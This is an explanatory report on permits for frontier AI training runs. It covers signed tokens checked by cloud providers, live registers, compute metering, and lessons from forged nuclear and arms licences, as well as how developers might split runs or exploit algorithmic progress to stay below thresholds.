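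The peak depends on the number format. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with less precise 8-bit numbers. The figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers, the same order could yield 4.1 × 10^26 operations at 40% efficiency and just over 10^27 at peak. The Commission counts operations equally whatever their format, so a developer that planned a 16-bit run but used 8-bit numbers from the first day would reach the ceiling after 78 days. A provider that looked only at chip-hours would not notice, so the permit should specify the format. If a chip uses several formats at once and the provider can't separate them, the Joint Research Centre recommends assuming the fastest.

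### What the token contains

Once the issuer has granted the permit, it writes the limits into the token. The entries below are for the example run.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company name and registration number | Another company using the token |
| Run identifier | Number of the approved application | The developer using the approval for its next model |
| Named providers | One cloud company, for all 50,000 chips | The developer obtaining the full amount from several providers |
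| Maximum operations | 2.67 × 10^26 in 16-bit format, and 144 million chip-hours | Training beyond what the issuer reviewed |
| Chip count | 50,000 H100s | Training much faster than planned |
| Dates | 1 March to 28 June 2027 | The developer saving an approval until the evidence behind it is out of date |
| Conditions | Pause at 10^26 operations until the issuer has seen test results | Training past a warning sign |
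| Serial number | A new number for every version | The developer using a cancelled or outdated token |

The token limits the number of chips as well as chip-hours to restrict how much training could happen before the issuer reacts to a problem. With 200,000 chips, the developer could use up 144 million chip-hours in 30 days, and each day the issuer took to react would allow four times as much training as the permitted number of chips would.

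A developer that rents from two companies needs a token that divides the run between them, for example 30,000 chips from one and 20,000 from the other, with a separate ceiling for each. Each provider sees only its own meter, so with a single shared ceiling each might supply the full amount. (Developers who deliberately spread a run among providers without a permit are a harder problem.)

### How a digital signature works

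A token is a short computer file that anybody could imitate, so the provider checks the issuer's digital signature to tell whether it is genuine.

The issuer's software generates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The issuer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a token, the software combines the token's text with the private key to produce the signature, a string of characters. The provider's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If the developer has changed the ceiling from 2.67 × 10^26 to 8.67 × 10^26, the check fails. The developer can't calculate a new signature for the altered text without the private key, and working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long.

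A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the issuer's private key approved this exact text, but not that the developer's application was truthful or that the permit is still in force.

The issuer could use existing technology. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model*, a short guide to the W3C standard, describes the roles of issuer, holder and verifier, and mentions passports and licences among the documents the standard can represent digitally. For a run permit, the holder would be the developer and the verifier would be the compute provider. W3C adopted version 2.0 as a standard in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. The issuer would still have to define the fields for compute, and providers would have to agree on what each one means, including whether a chip that breaks down and sits idle for a day still uses up chip-hours.

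### Checking whether the permit is still in force

The developer sends the token to the provider with its order. The provider can check the signature offline, in a fraction of a second, using only the public key.

Suppose the issuer revokes the permit on 30 April, after thieves break into the developer's systems. The provider's copy of the token is unchanged, and its signature still passes verification. Unless the provider contacts the issuer, it will go on supplying chips until 28 June.

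The issuer would keep a live online register of permit serial numbers, showing whether each permit is in force, suspended, revoked or replaced. The provider would query the register before releasing the chips and at least once a day during the run. Each reply would be signed and dated, so the provider could keep it as proof. Web browsers can check the certificates that prove a site's identity in a similar way, using published lists of cancelled certificates or querying the status of a single one. The register could also record which provider had accepted a token and for how many chip-hours, so that a second provider would see that the developer had already used it.

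The rules also need to cover what the provider should do if the register fails. The provider should wait before starting a new order, which delays the developer but doesn't interrupt any training. Stopping the example run at once would leave its 50,000 chips idle, at a cost of $3.6 million a day if each rents for $3 an hour. The provider could instead continue a run already in progress for up to 72 hours after the last valid reply. In that time the example run would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5% of its planned total, so the developer would gain little even if the issuer revoked the permit during the outage.

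The issuer could also sign tokens that last only a week and renew them automatically. To revoke a permit, it would stop renewing the token. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar mechanism in hardware, a security processor that would block an AI chip unless the chip received regular updates, for instance every three months. A cloud company doesn't need such hardware to stop a customer because it already controls access. But with a weekly token, a developer could keep training for up to seven days after a revocation, more than twice as long as the 72-hour rule allows. Short-lived tokens would therefore work better as a backup for the register than as a replacement.

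### Releasing the chips and metering their use

Before releasing the chips, the provider compares the token with its own records. The developer named in the token must be the customer whose identity the provider has verified, and the token must list the provider. The order must also fit the token's chip count, dates and chip-hour limit. The example order passes, because 50,000 chips for 120 days come to exactly 144 million chip-hours.

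The provider should then reserve these chips for the permitted run alone. The same developer may be renting another 100,000 chips to serve its users, and if the two kinds of work shared chips, the provider could not tell which operations belonged to the run. The Joint Research Centre notes that current tools cannot measure how much of a chip's utilisation comes from each program running on it, and that separate hardware would avoid this problem.

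The provider can start from its billing records, which a customer can hardly falsify, according to Heim and colleagues. For the example run, they show that the developer used at most 5.1 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit format, but not whether it stayed below 2.67 × 10^26.

To count the operations in a run, the provider has to measure what the hardware did. Counters on each chip record how many instructions it has carried out. The provider can also measure the data moving in and out of a chip's memory, the traffic between machines and the power they draw. Power is the least precise of these measures because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Even a precise count is only an upper limit for the run, since some of the operations may have served another purpose.

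Providers already hold much of this information. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of a range of cloud companies and interviewed six of them. They found that providers routinely collect power and network data for whole clusters, and that some collect readings from individual machines. Counters that separate 16-bit from 8-bit work give more detail than providers usually collect on one customer, and providers would have to state in their terms of service how they would use the data. The counters are also difficult to read when a customer rents "bare metal" machines and controls all the software on them. A permit for a run of this size could therefore require a rental arrangement that lets the provider read the counters.

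*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) warns that current chips offer little usage data that an outsider can trust if a well-equipped operator has tampered with the chips. This is less of a problem when a separate company owns and runs the machines, as in the example.

A daily total of operations would be enough to compare with the ceiling, so the provider would not have to send the issuer a log for every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so the Joint Research Centre suggests that regulators accept averages for the number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time.

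### Customers who order chips without a token

A customer might order 50,000 chips without a token and say it only wants to serve a finished model. The provider then has to work out what kind of job the chips are doing, which is called *workload classification*. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider collect a declaration from the customer, compare it with automated measurements and investigate doubtful cases. The best classifiers they cited could identify the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if the provider had to report every suspicious result to a regulator.

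Results since then have been better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using routine chip readings without access to code or data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% by measuring the power draw of a single H200 chip with a probe. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, so both experiments were far smaller than a frontier run. Large runs may well be easier to recognise, but a provider should still treat a positive result as a reason to question the customer, not as proof.

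A developer with a token has little reason to disguise its work on the permitted chips, since everything it does there counts. But it could also generate training data on chips it rents to serve users. The Commission would include that work in the model's training compute, but to the provider it would look like ordinary service to users, so the issuer would have to rely on the developer to report it.

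### Conditions that the provider cannot check

The provider could enforce the ceiling, the chip count and the dates in the example token without seeing the customer's code or data. It could not enforce a ban on training with biological sequence data, or a requirement to use a certain safeguard, because checking those conditions would mean looking at the code and data. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies don't normally look at either without permission, except to keep the cluster working or when the law compels them.

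The provider also cannot confirm that the developer is training the model described in its application. The run identifier links the order to an approval, but the developer could train a quite different model within the limits on chips and operations, and the meter would show much the same totals. Only an inspection of the developer's records, or a tool that can certify the contents of a run, would reveal the difference.

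Confidential computing might eventually provide such a tool, and Nvidia's H100 already supports it. But Petrie and colleagues noted that, as of April 2025, the available versions did not yet support workloads that run across several AI chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them.

Until then, the token should separate the conditions that the provider enforces from those that the developer must prove to the issuer. A pause can connect the two. In the example, the provider suspends access when the run reaches 10^26 operations, on about day 59. The developer tests the partly trained model and sends the results to the issuer. When the issuer is satisfied, it changes the status in the register, and the provider restores access without seeing the test or the model. The chips would stand idle during the pause, so the issuer would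 need to have staff ready that day or let the developer use the chips for other approved work.

### Thirty more days

On 1 June, the developer asks to keep the chips for another 30 days, until 28 July, which would raise the total from 144 million to 180 million chip-hours. The provider can't agree to this alone because the order would exceed the token's limits, and editing the token would invalidate its signature. The issuer would have to sign a new token with a new serial number and mark the old one as replaced.

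Whether it should do so depends on why the developer needs the time. If the hardware has been unreliable and the chips have averaged only 32% of their peak, the developer would have performed 1.64 × 10^26 operations by 28 June and would reach the planned 2.05 × 10^26 on 28 July. The issuer has already approved a run of that size, so it could change the dates and the chip-hours without a new review of the risks.

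But the chips may have averaged 40%, as planned, and the developer may want a stronger model. The extra month would then bring the run to 2.56 × 10^26 operations, a quarter more than the plan. This is still below the ceiling of 2.67 × 10^26, but the developer would be using a margin meant for errors in the estimate to do more training. The issuer should ask for a new forecast of the model's abilities. If it approves the larger run, it could raise the ceiling to 3.33 × 10^26 to restore the 30% margin.

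The provider's measurements would show which explanation was true. By the end of May, the slow run would have performed 1.26 × 10^26 operations and the on-schedule run 1.57 × 10^26. The billing records would show about 110 million chip-hours in either case.

If the issuer has not decided by 28 June, the provider must withdraw the chips. The developer can save the partly trained model and resume later, but by then the provider may have promised the chips to someone else. The original permit could prevent this by letting a slow run continue for a few weeks past its end date, as long as it stayed within the 2.05 × 10^26 operations the issuer had reviewed.

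### Revoking the permit and closing the run

To revoke the permit on 30 April, the issuer would change the permit's status in the register and alert the provider directly. The alert would go through the kind of formal channel that Heim and colleagues say governments still need to set up. The provider would give the developer a short time to save its work and then cut off access. If the issuer only had questions, it could suspend the permit or have the provider reduce the number of chips until it got answers.

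Revoking the token cannot undo training that has already taken place. By the end of April, the example run would have performed about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and the developer would still have the partly trained model, which might be good enough to use. The issuer would need a separate legal power to make the developer delete the model or keep it locked away, and the provider could not enforce such an order once the developer had copied the file elsewhere.

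If the run finishes normally, the provider reports the chip-hours and the measured operations to the issuer. The developer reports the model's active parameters, the amount of training text and any compute used elsewhere, and the issuer compares the two reports. Suppose the provider measured 2.05 × 10^26 operations, but the developer reports 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text. The second formula gives 1.2 × 10^26, which leaves 8.5 × 10^25 operations unexplained. The developer may have used them to generate data or for reinforcement learning, or it may have trained a second model that it did not declare.

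The Joint Research Centre also suggests comparing a model's abilities with its declared compute, since a model much stronger than expected may have had more training than the developer reported. But better algorithms would have the same effect, and algorithms have been improving quickly, so a mismatch can justify further questions but hardly a penalty.

Once the issuer accepts the reports, it marks the serial number as closed. The approximately 6 × 10^25 unused operations below the ceiling expire with the token, so the developer cannot use them for its next model.

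## Can a token be forged, borrowed or obtained by deception?

A permit check can fail in five ways. Someone could counterfeit a permit, or steal the issuer's private key and sign false tokens with it. A company could use a genuine token issued to another company or for a different training run. A developer could get a genuine permit by lying in its application. And a provider could supply the chips without checking for a permit.

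The table shows how much each of five safeguards would help. Its entries are inferred from how the token would work and from other trades where sellers must check a buyer's government licence.

| Failure | Digital signature | Live lookup | Naming one run | Audits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit permit | Nearly stops it | Stops it, even for paper permits | No help | Little help | Some deterrence |
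| Stolen issuer's key | No help | Stops it, unless the thief also controls the register | No help | Reveal it later | Little help |
| Genuine token, wrong company or run | Helps if the developer also signs its order | Stops reuse with a second provider | Stops use by another customer | Needed to detect a different model | Some deterrence |
| Permit obtained by lying | Only preserves evidence | No help until the issuer finds out | Limits the compute at stake | Main safeguard | Main deterrent |
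| Provider that does not check | No help | Missing queries can reveal it | No help | Main safeguard | Main deterrent |

### Counterfeit licences for radioactive material

In the United States, a company needs a licence to possess dangerous amounts of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licence, or a state does under an agreement with it. The seller must check that the buyer has one.

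The amount determines how strictly the seller must check. Regulators rank amounts from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. For categories 1 and 2, the seller has to confirm the licence with the regulator or through the License Verification System, an online service the NRC introduced in 2013. For category 3, which can still permanently injure someone who handles it, the seller may accept a copy of the licence.

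The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the weaker rule. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators sent forged licences to two American sellers of category 3 material. Both sellers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped the material to GAO's shell companies. The investigators refused each delivery, so the material went back to the sellers. They did not try to buy category 1 or 2 amounts, because sellers would have had to confirm the licence. But the two purchases showed that a buyer might put together a category 2 amount from several category 3 orders.

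NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that GAO had set up five shell companies with websites but no premises, and that a third order failed. The foreign seller contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence, and the state recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

That seller exposed a forged paper licence just by asking the right authority. For AI chips, a live lookup in the issuer's register would therefore stop most counterfeits by itself. A signature also lets the provider's software detect a forged or altered token immediately, even when the register is unavailable.

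The NRC's experience suggests that live checks can work on a fairly large scale. NRC figures put transfers of category 1 and 2 material at about 11,000 a year, and every transfer requires a live check. However, NRC officials told GAO that fully automating the checks was impractical because the licences were so complex. A computer would have to work out how much each buyer already held and how much more its licence allowed. Checks on a run permit would be easier to automate, since the permit would state its limits as a few numbers and the register could record how many chip-hours each provider had already committed.

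A signed token would have prevented both of the 2022 purchases only if the sellers could not have accepted a paper licence instead. If providers could accept scanned letters whenever the register was down, forgers would send them. The law should therefore make the token the only valid proof of a permit.

Forgery has also helped arms dealers evade embargoes. Arms exporters ask for an *end-user certificate*, which identifies the final recipient. *Brokering and arms diversion* (2025) describes how a dealer used a Guinean certificate to resell rifles to a company in Guinea. The arms broker Viktor Bout then flew the rifles to Liberia, which was under an embargo. Both the Guinean authorities and the company said that the certificate was forged. They may have been right, but they also had an obvious reason to disown a genuine certificate. A digital signature would at least have shown whether someone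 with the government's key had signed it.

### Stolen signing keys

Someone who stole the issuer's private key could sign a token for any company and any amount of compute, and the provider's software would accept the signature. But the token's serial number would not appear in the issuer's register, so a live lookup would reveal the forgery.

This protection fails if the thief can also forge the register's replies. The issuer should therefore sign those replies with a different key, kept on separate computers under separate staff, and require two officials to approve every new token. After a theft, it would have to publish a new public key and sign every current token again. With few permits in force, that might take only a day or two.

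The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has had to plan for stolen signing keys in its system for ordering the most tightly controlled drugs. According to DEA's *CSOS (Controlled Substances Ordering System) Q&A*, pharmacies, distributors and manufacturers can order these drugs electronically if they sign the order with a key that the DEA has certified. The buyer signs the order in this system, whereas the government would sign the approval in a run permit.

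DEA's *Electronic Orders for Controlled Substances* (2005) gives three reasons for choosing digital signatures: they show who placed the order, reveal any later changes to it and prevent the buyer from denying having signed it. According to DEA's *About Digital Certificates*, suppliers must verify the buyer's certificate with the agency before filling an order.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Obtaining and Using Digital Certificates for Electronic Orders*, a buyer must report a stolen key within 24 hours of confirming the theft, and the DEA then cancels the certificate. The same rules give the buyer six hours to report that an employee with power of attorney to sign orders has left. The rules are an example of a careful system, but they don't measure how often thieves or former employees get past it.

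If someone steals a buyer's key, only that buyer's orders are at risk. Someone who stole the DEA's own key could certify buyers who did not exist, and the issuer of run permits would face a danger closer to that one.

### Tokens that someone else uses

The example token names the developer, the provider and the run, so a rival could not use a copy under its own name or take it to another provider.

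The Small Arms Survey (2008) shows what can happen when an approval leaves these details out. A dealer who has a blank end-user certificate with the necessary signatures and stamps can ship weapons almost anywhere at little risk, because often nobody checks whether the certificate is authentic.

Naming the developer in the token does not stop an impostor who has taken over the developer's account. The issuer could follow the DEA's example and require the developer to sign each order with its own key, so that a thief would need both the key and the token. The DEA also requires a separate certificate for each location to which a buyer orders drugs. A developer could similarly have a separate key for each run, so that a key stolen from one run could not be used for another.

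A developer that orders the chips honestly and then lets another company use them is harder to detect, because the token, account and order would all be valid. The Small Arms Survey found a similar problem in the arms trade, where weapons can be diverted years after the authorised user receives them. A cloud company is in a better position than an arms exporter because it still controls the chips. It can ban subletting in the contract, investigate logins from unfamiliar organisations and cut off access if it finds a breach. The developer would also give up compute it needed for its own run, since the ceiling covers everything done on the permitted chips.

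A developer could also use its own token to train a different model from the one described in its application, and the provider's meter would not reveal the switch. The issuer should therefore inspect the training records during the run, while it can still stop the work.

### Genuine permits obtained by lying

In an earlier test, GAO obtained a real licence for a company that existed only on paper. Investigators incorporated two bogus companies and applied for one licence from the NRC and another from a state (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007, *Nuclear Security*). Nine days after they mailed the NRC application, an examiner called to ask for corrections. One was a promise to bring the machines back to the company's office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office or construction site, but the investigators faxed the promise. The NRC approved the application four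 days after the final correction, and the process took four weeks in all.

The NRC had recently given its examiners 12 screening criteria, including an internet search for the company, but the examiners could skip these checks if nothing seemed suspicious. The state's examiner, by contrast, said she would visit the premises before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew the application.

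They then altered the NRC's licence so that it no longer limited how much material the company could buy. Two suppliers accepted the altered copy and offered to sell, and one proposed a volume discount on twice as many machines as the investigators had requested. GAO bought nothing, but the machines on offer contained enough material to reach category 3. If the suppliers had called the NRC, they would have learned that the bogus company's licence was valid but only for a limited amount.

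The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it heard the results. It then announced that every new applicant for these materials would either receive a visit or have to come in and prove that it was genuine (NRC, 2007).

GAO tried again with three fictitious companies (*Nuclear Security*, 2016). This time it rented a vacant space for each company but did nothing to make it look like a working business. Officials visited all three, and two failed to get a licence because of what the officials found. The third got one because the official accepted GAO's assurances without looking closely at the business. Investigators used that licence to secure commitments from sellers that added up to a category 2 amount. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require officials to visit all unknown applicants and ask about their security.

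Across the two tests, GAO made five applications and obtained two licences. The sample is small, but in both successful cases an official relied on the applicant's word. A digital signature would not have helped, because the NRC or the state would itself have signed the licence, and a live lookup would have confirmed that the licence was valid.

An applicant for a run permit would probably be a real company, so it would be more likely to lie about the run than about its identity. It might leave out worrying test results from its last model, exaggerate its security or understate what the new model was meant to do. To detect this, the issuer would need to repeat some of the applicant's tests, read its internal records and interview engineers without their managers present. Heim and colleagues warn that regulators often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies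 have growing incentives to obscure the results. They also point out that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act had developed robust spot checks.

Cryptography therefore does very little against a dishonest application. A developer that digitally signs its application cannot later claim that someone else wrote the false statement, so the developer is easier to punish. The register also lets the issuer stop the run within a day of discovering the lie, but the issuer still has to discover it.

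### Providers that do not check

One of the suppliers in the 2007 test told the investigators that it never checked licences with the NRC. According to Kutz and colleagues, its staff looked for the front page of the licence and checked that the order did not exceed the limit printed there. The two sellers in 2022 could also rely on a copy. The foreign seller that exposed the forged licence went further than American rules required and lost a sale as a result.

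The arms trade has a similar problem. Bromley and Griffiths found in *End-User Certificates* that international standards and national practices for issuing and verifying these certificates were not always adequate or properly monitored.

The United States still does not require live checks for category 3 material. GAO recommended them in 2016, but the NRC's staff advised against them the following year. In December 2021 the commissioners told the staff to draft a rule, and the staff submitted one a year later. The commissioners then split two to two. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Wright opposed the stricter checks on buyers' licences but supported some minor updates. The NRC abandoned the rule in April 2024, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

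GAO reports that by March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on live checks for category 3. The agency had also postponed tests of QR codes and other security features for its licences, and expected to finish that work in early 2027. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman in June, again listed adding the security features among the agency's most important unfinished tasks. A bill in Congress would require stronger verification, but GAO found that it had made no progress in the year after its introduction.

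Other proposed changes would relax the rules. In May, the NRC (2026) proposed letting some users, including users of portable gauges, register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the requirements instead of applying for an individual licence. Portable gauges appear to be the kind of machine that GAO arranged to buy in 2007. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes less frequent security training and fewer checks on stored material. It lists no change to the live licence check for these larger amounts.

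A permit law for AI should therefore require from the start a live lookup for every order above the threshold. If legislators postpone this requirement, sellers may get used to the weaker check and regulators may never agree to replace it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that customer checks and licences invite evasion unless someone verifies afterwards that companies followed the rules. For run permits, auditors could compare the largest bills a provider sent to customers with the queries it sent to the register. If the provider had rented out 50,000 chips for four months and never looked up a permit, the auditors would know which contract to examine.

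The issuer could also test providers with false orders, as GAO did. An unknown company asking for 50,000 chips would raise suspicion whatever its token looked like, so the issuer would need a well-known developer to help. That developer could present an expired or altered token with an otherwise ordinary order to see whether the provider noticed.

Penalties would have to be large because the orders are large. At $3 per chip-hour, the example order of 50,000 chips for 120 days is worth $432 million. If the provider would earn a 30% profit on it, or about $130 million, and auditors catch one unlawful order in four, a fine would have to exceed $518 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. If auditors caught nine in ten, a fine of $144 million would be enough. A provider that belongs to the developer has more reasons to ignore violations, and fines may affect it differently.

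### How buying chips differs from buying a radioactive source

The trade in radioactive material has far more buyers than the market for frontier-scale compute. The NRC has about 2,700 active licences, and the states it has agreements with regulate about 20,000 licensees. An examiner or a seller cannot know them all, and small, unknown companies are ordinary customers, so GAO's shell companies could pass as legitimate with little more than a website and a forged document.

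A shell company would find it much harder to order 50,000 chips. It would need hundreds of millions of dollars, a credible technical team and an explanation for why nobody in the industry had heard of it. GAO's investigators had to deceive each seller only until the material shipped, but this company would have to keep up the deception for 120 days, while the provider's engineers worked with its staff and the provider looked up its permit every day.

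This protection weakens as the threshold falls. At the same price, a run of 10^25 operations on 3,250 H100s for 90 days costs about $21 million. Many more companies can afford that, including some that a cloud provider has never dealt with, so a false identity would be easier to sustain.

A cloud provider can also correct a mistake more easily than a seller of radioactive material, who cannot switch the material off after delivering it. If the issuer finds out during a training run that the developer lied, the provider can stop the run the same day, although the developer may keep a partly trained model.

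GAO and the NRC also disagreed about how much harm one successful deception could do. GAO estimated that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material could lead to hundreds of deaths during evacuations and cost billions of dollars. The NRC replied that GAO had given too little weight to how unlikely such an attack was, and saw no basis for imposing live checks immediately. Supporters of run permits worry about much larger harms, including AI systems that humans cannot control. If they are right, an issuer that granted two out of five dishonest applications, as regulators did in GAO's tests, would be far too lax.

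## Can a run that matters stay below the threshold?

A developer whose training run stays below the threshold needs no permit, so it has no reason to forge one. It could split a large run among providers so that none supplies enough compute to trigger the check, or it could find a way to train an equally strong model with less compute. Splitting the run would be illegal, and the permit issuer has several ways to discover it. Training with less compute is the more serious problem for a permit rule because it is legal and developers already work hard at it to save money.

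### One run, four cloud companies

*Splitting* means dividing one project among accounts, providers or periods so that no part crosses the threshold. In the earlier example, 50,000 H100s running for 120 days would perform 2.05 × 10^26 operations. If the developer instead rents 12,500 chips from each of four cloud companies, each company supplies about 0.51 × 10^26 operations, roughly half of a 10^26 threshold, and has no reason to ask for a permit. The developer still needs one because the law applies to the whole run, but none of the companies that could withhold the chips knows that.

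A more cautious estimate helps only a little. If providers had to assume that chips always ran at their theoretical peak, each of the four would calculate that the developer could perform 1.28 × 10^26 operations and would have to ask the developer for a permit. The developer could then use six companies instead. Customers likely to use only 0.4 × 10^26 operations would also have to apply for permits they did not need.

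A single provider can deal with some splitting by itself. If the developer opens four accounts under four subsidiaries, the provider can use its know-your-customer (KYC) records to total their compute by beneficial owner. The usual test, ownership of at least 25% of a company, is a rough guide. A company split equally among five partners might have no beneficial owner, while an investor with 25% of two rival developers would make them look like one customer. The issuer would need some discretion to combine or separate totals, perhaps by asking who will own the finished model.

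A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting a training run over time, so the law should count all the compute that has gone into a model since its training began. If the count covered only the past 12 months, the developer could save a partly trained model and resume training it once the earlier compute no longer counted.

### A shared ledger of large orders

Finding a run that a developer has split among companies requires adding up the orders. The issuer could keep a shared ledger of orders alongside its register of permits. For every order above a modest size, say 10^24 operations, the provider would enter the customer's registration number, its beneficial owners, the type and number of chips, and the dates. Before accepting an order, the provider would check the ledger to see whether the new order would take the customer's total past 10^26 operations.

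In the example, the first company's order would bring the developer's total to 0.51 × 10^26 operations, so that company could go ahead without a permit. The next order would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26, so the second company would have to ask for a permit. The issuer would also need to alert the first company, which might already have released its chips.

The ledger would be less informative about the biggest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet could perform 10^26 operations in under two days, and OpenAI rents from several companies for ordinary commercial reasons, so its total would always be above the threshold. For such customers, the issuer needs to know which orders belong to the same run. Developers could declare a run identifier or another purpose, such as serving users, with each large order, and auditors could compare the declarations with the developers' internal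 records. Without them, the ledger would mainly help the issuer find companies that nobody expected to be training a frontier model.

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and some customers avoid a report by making several smaller transactions, which the law calls *structuring*. The defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) was a gambler who owed a casino $160,000. He went from bank to bank in the casino's limousine, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each, so no bank had to file a report. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

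Banks must now add together a customer's cash transactions during a business day and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting rules, is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. A permit law could likewise make it an offence to divide a training run to avoid the check, even if the model turned out to be safe. Proving that purpose might be difficult, because a developer can have good reasons to rent from several companies. But the parts of a run have to exchange data and produce one model, so they leave more evidence than a few bank transactions.

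The ledger would create a privacy risk because it would hold the size and timing of every large AI project in the country. A competitor who saw an order for 50,000 chips could guess when the next model was due. Providers would also have to hand over their customer lists. The issuer could reduce the risk by answering each query with only a yes or no, so that no provider learned which others a customer had used. It could also leave out customers below the 10^24 cut-off, which corresponds to a bill of about $2.1 million at $3 per chip-hour. Replacing company names with scrambled codes would add little protection, because so few companies place orders this large that a thief could identify most of them from the amounts.

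### Lower limits and limits on speed

Lower limits make splitting the order more work. The table shows how many providers the developer would need for each one's share of the 50,000 chips to stay below various limits.

| Limit that applies to each provider | Providers needed to stay below it |
|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, at 40% of peak speed | 3 |
| 10^26 operations, at peak speed | 6 |
| 10^19 operations per second, at peak speed | 5 |
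| 10^18 operations per second, at peak speed | 50 |
| 10^25 operations, at 40% of peak speed | 21 |
| 10^24 operations, at 40% of peak speed | 206 |

With a reporting limit of 10^25 operations, the developer would have to find 21 companies that each had about 2,400 H100s to spare and persuade them all to let their chips work together, which is probably impractical. Reaching the limit would only have to trigger an entry in the ledger, so a customer would not need a permit unless its total passed 10^26.

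With a limit on the rate of compute, the provider knows whether an order exceeds the limit as soon as it receives the order, without having to guess how long the customer will stay or how efficiently the chips will run. But the limit would also cover many customers who need no permit, because a fast cluster may be serving users and never train anything. It could also miss a developer who trained on a slower cluster for longer.

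### Can distant data centres train one model?

Splitting a run among companies is useful only if chips in different places can train a model together. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers have put them in the same building. In *distributed training*, chips at separate sites train one model over slower connections. Recent advances have made this more practical.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a well-funded developer that had at most two years and could use only clusters too small to fall under any registration rule proposed so far, connected by ordinary internet lines. The simulation suggests that such a developer could still exceed the thresholds in current laws. But the hardware for 10^26 operations would cost more than a hundred times as much as the hardware for 10^25, and the larger run would produce a model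 only about as good as a conventional run could with a fifth of the compute.

These figures come from a model that extrapolates from published experiments, most of them much smaller. Rahman says the extrapolations typically underestimate performance, and better techniques could lower the cost. Hiding a run in tiny clusters looks like a poor use of several billion dollars at 10^26 operations, but it looks affordable for a determined company at 10^25. That is a problem for proposals to lower the permit threshold to 10^25.

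The developer in the four-company example has an easier task because each of its sites is large. Rahman finds that costs rise much less when larger sites are available, and cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to link frontier-scale data centres. Developers may well link sites openly, since a single site might not have enough electricity for their biggest runs. A permit rule therefore cannot treat training across several sites as suspicious in itself.

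Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, using forensic accounting, and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) suggests that internet companies could also look for suspicious data transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might evade detection. If necessary, governments could register smaller clusters too, though this would make the system more intrusive.

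Most of these measures are for hidden hardware. When a developer rents from four cloud companies, each already knows where its chips are and who is paying for them, so the ledger would provide much of the evidence needed to detect a split run. Whistleblowers would also help, because the engineers who connected the four sites would know they were training one model.

### Most Claude models used less than 10^26 operations

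A developer that needs fewer than 10^26 operations has no reason to split a run, and Anthropic needed fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of these set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan, who disclosed the figure, credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training compute is no longer an adequate indicator of what a model can do.

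*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. If so, a provider applying a 10^26 threshold could have supplied all the compute for many of these models without asking for a permit.

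The disclosure covers most of the models, but Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then triple what a developer gets from its compute. A new model of the same strength would still need 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how the threshold could apply to a company's best models even if most of its models fall below it.

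### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress* lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, through better designs, data and training methods. Barnett gives estimates of its speed ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how many H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it would take at these rates to train a model that takes 10^26 operations now.

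| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32,500 chips | 10,800 | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | 32,500 chips | 3,250 | 325 |
| 60-fold | 32,500 chips | 540 | 9 |

Even the slowest rate would soon make a fixed threshold obsolete. A capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, would now take about 3 × 10^24.

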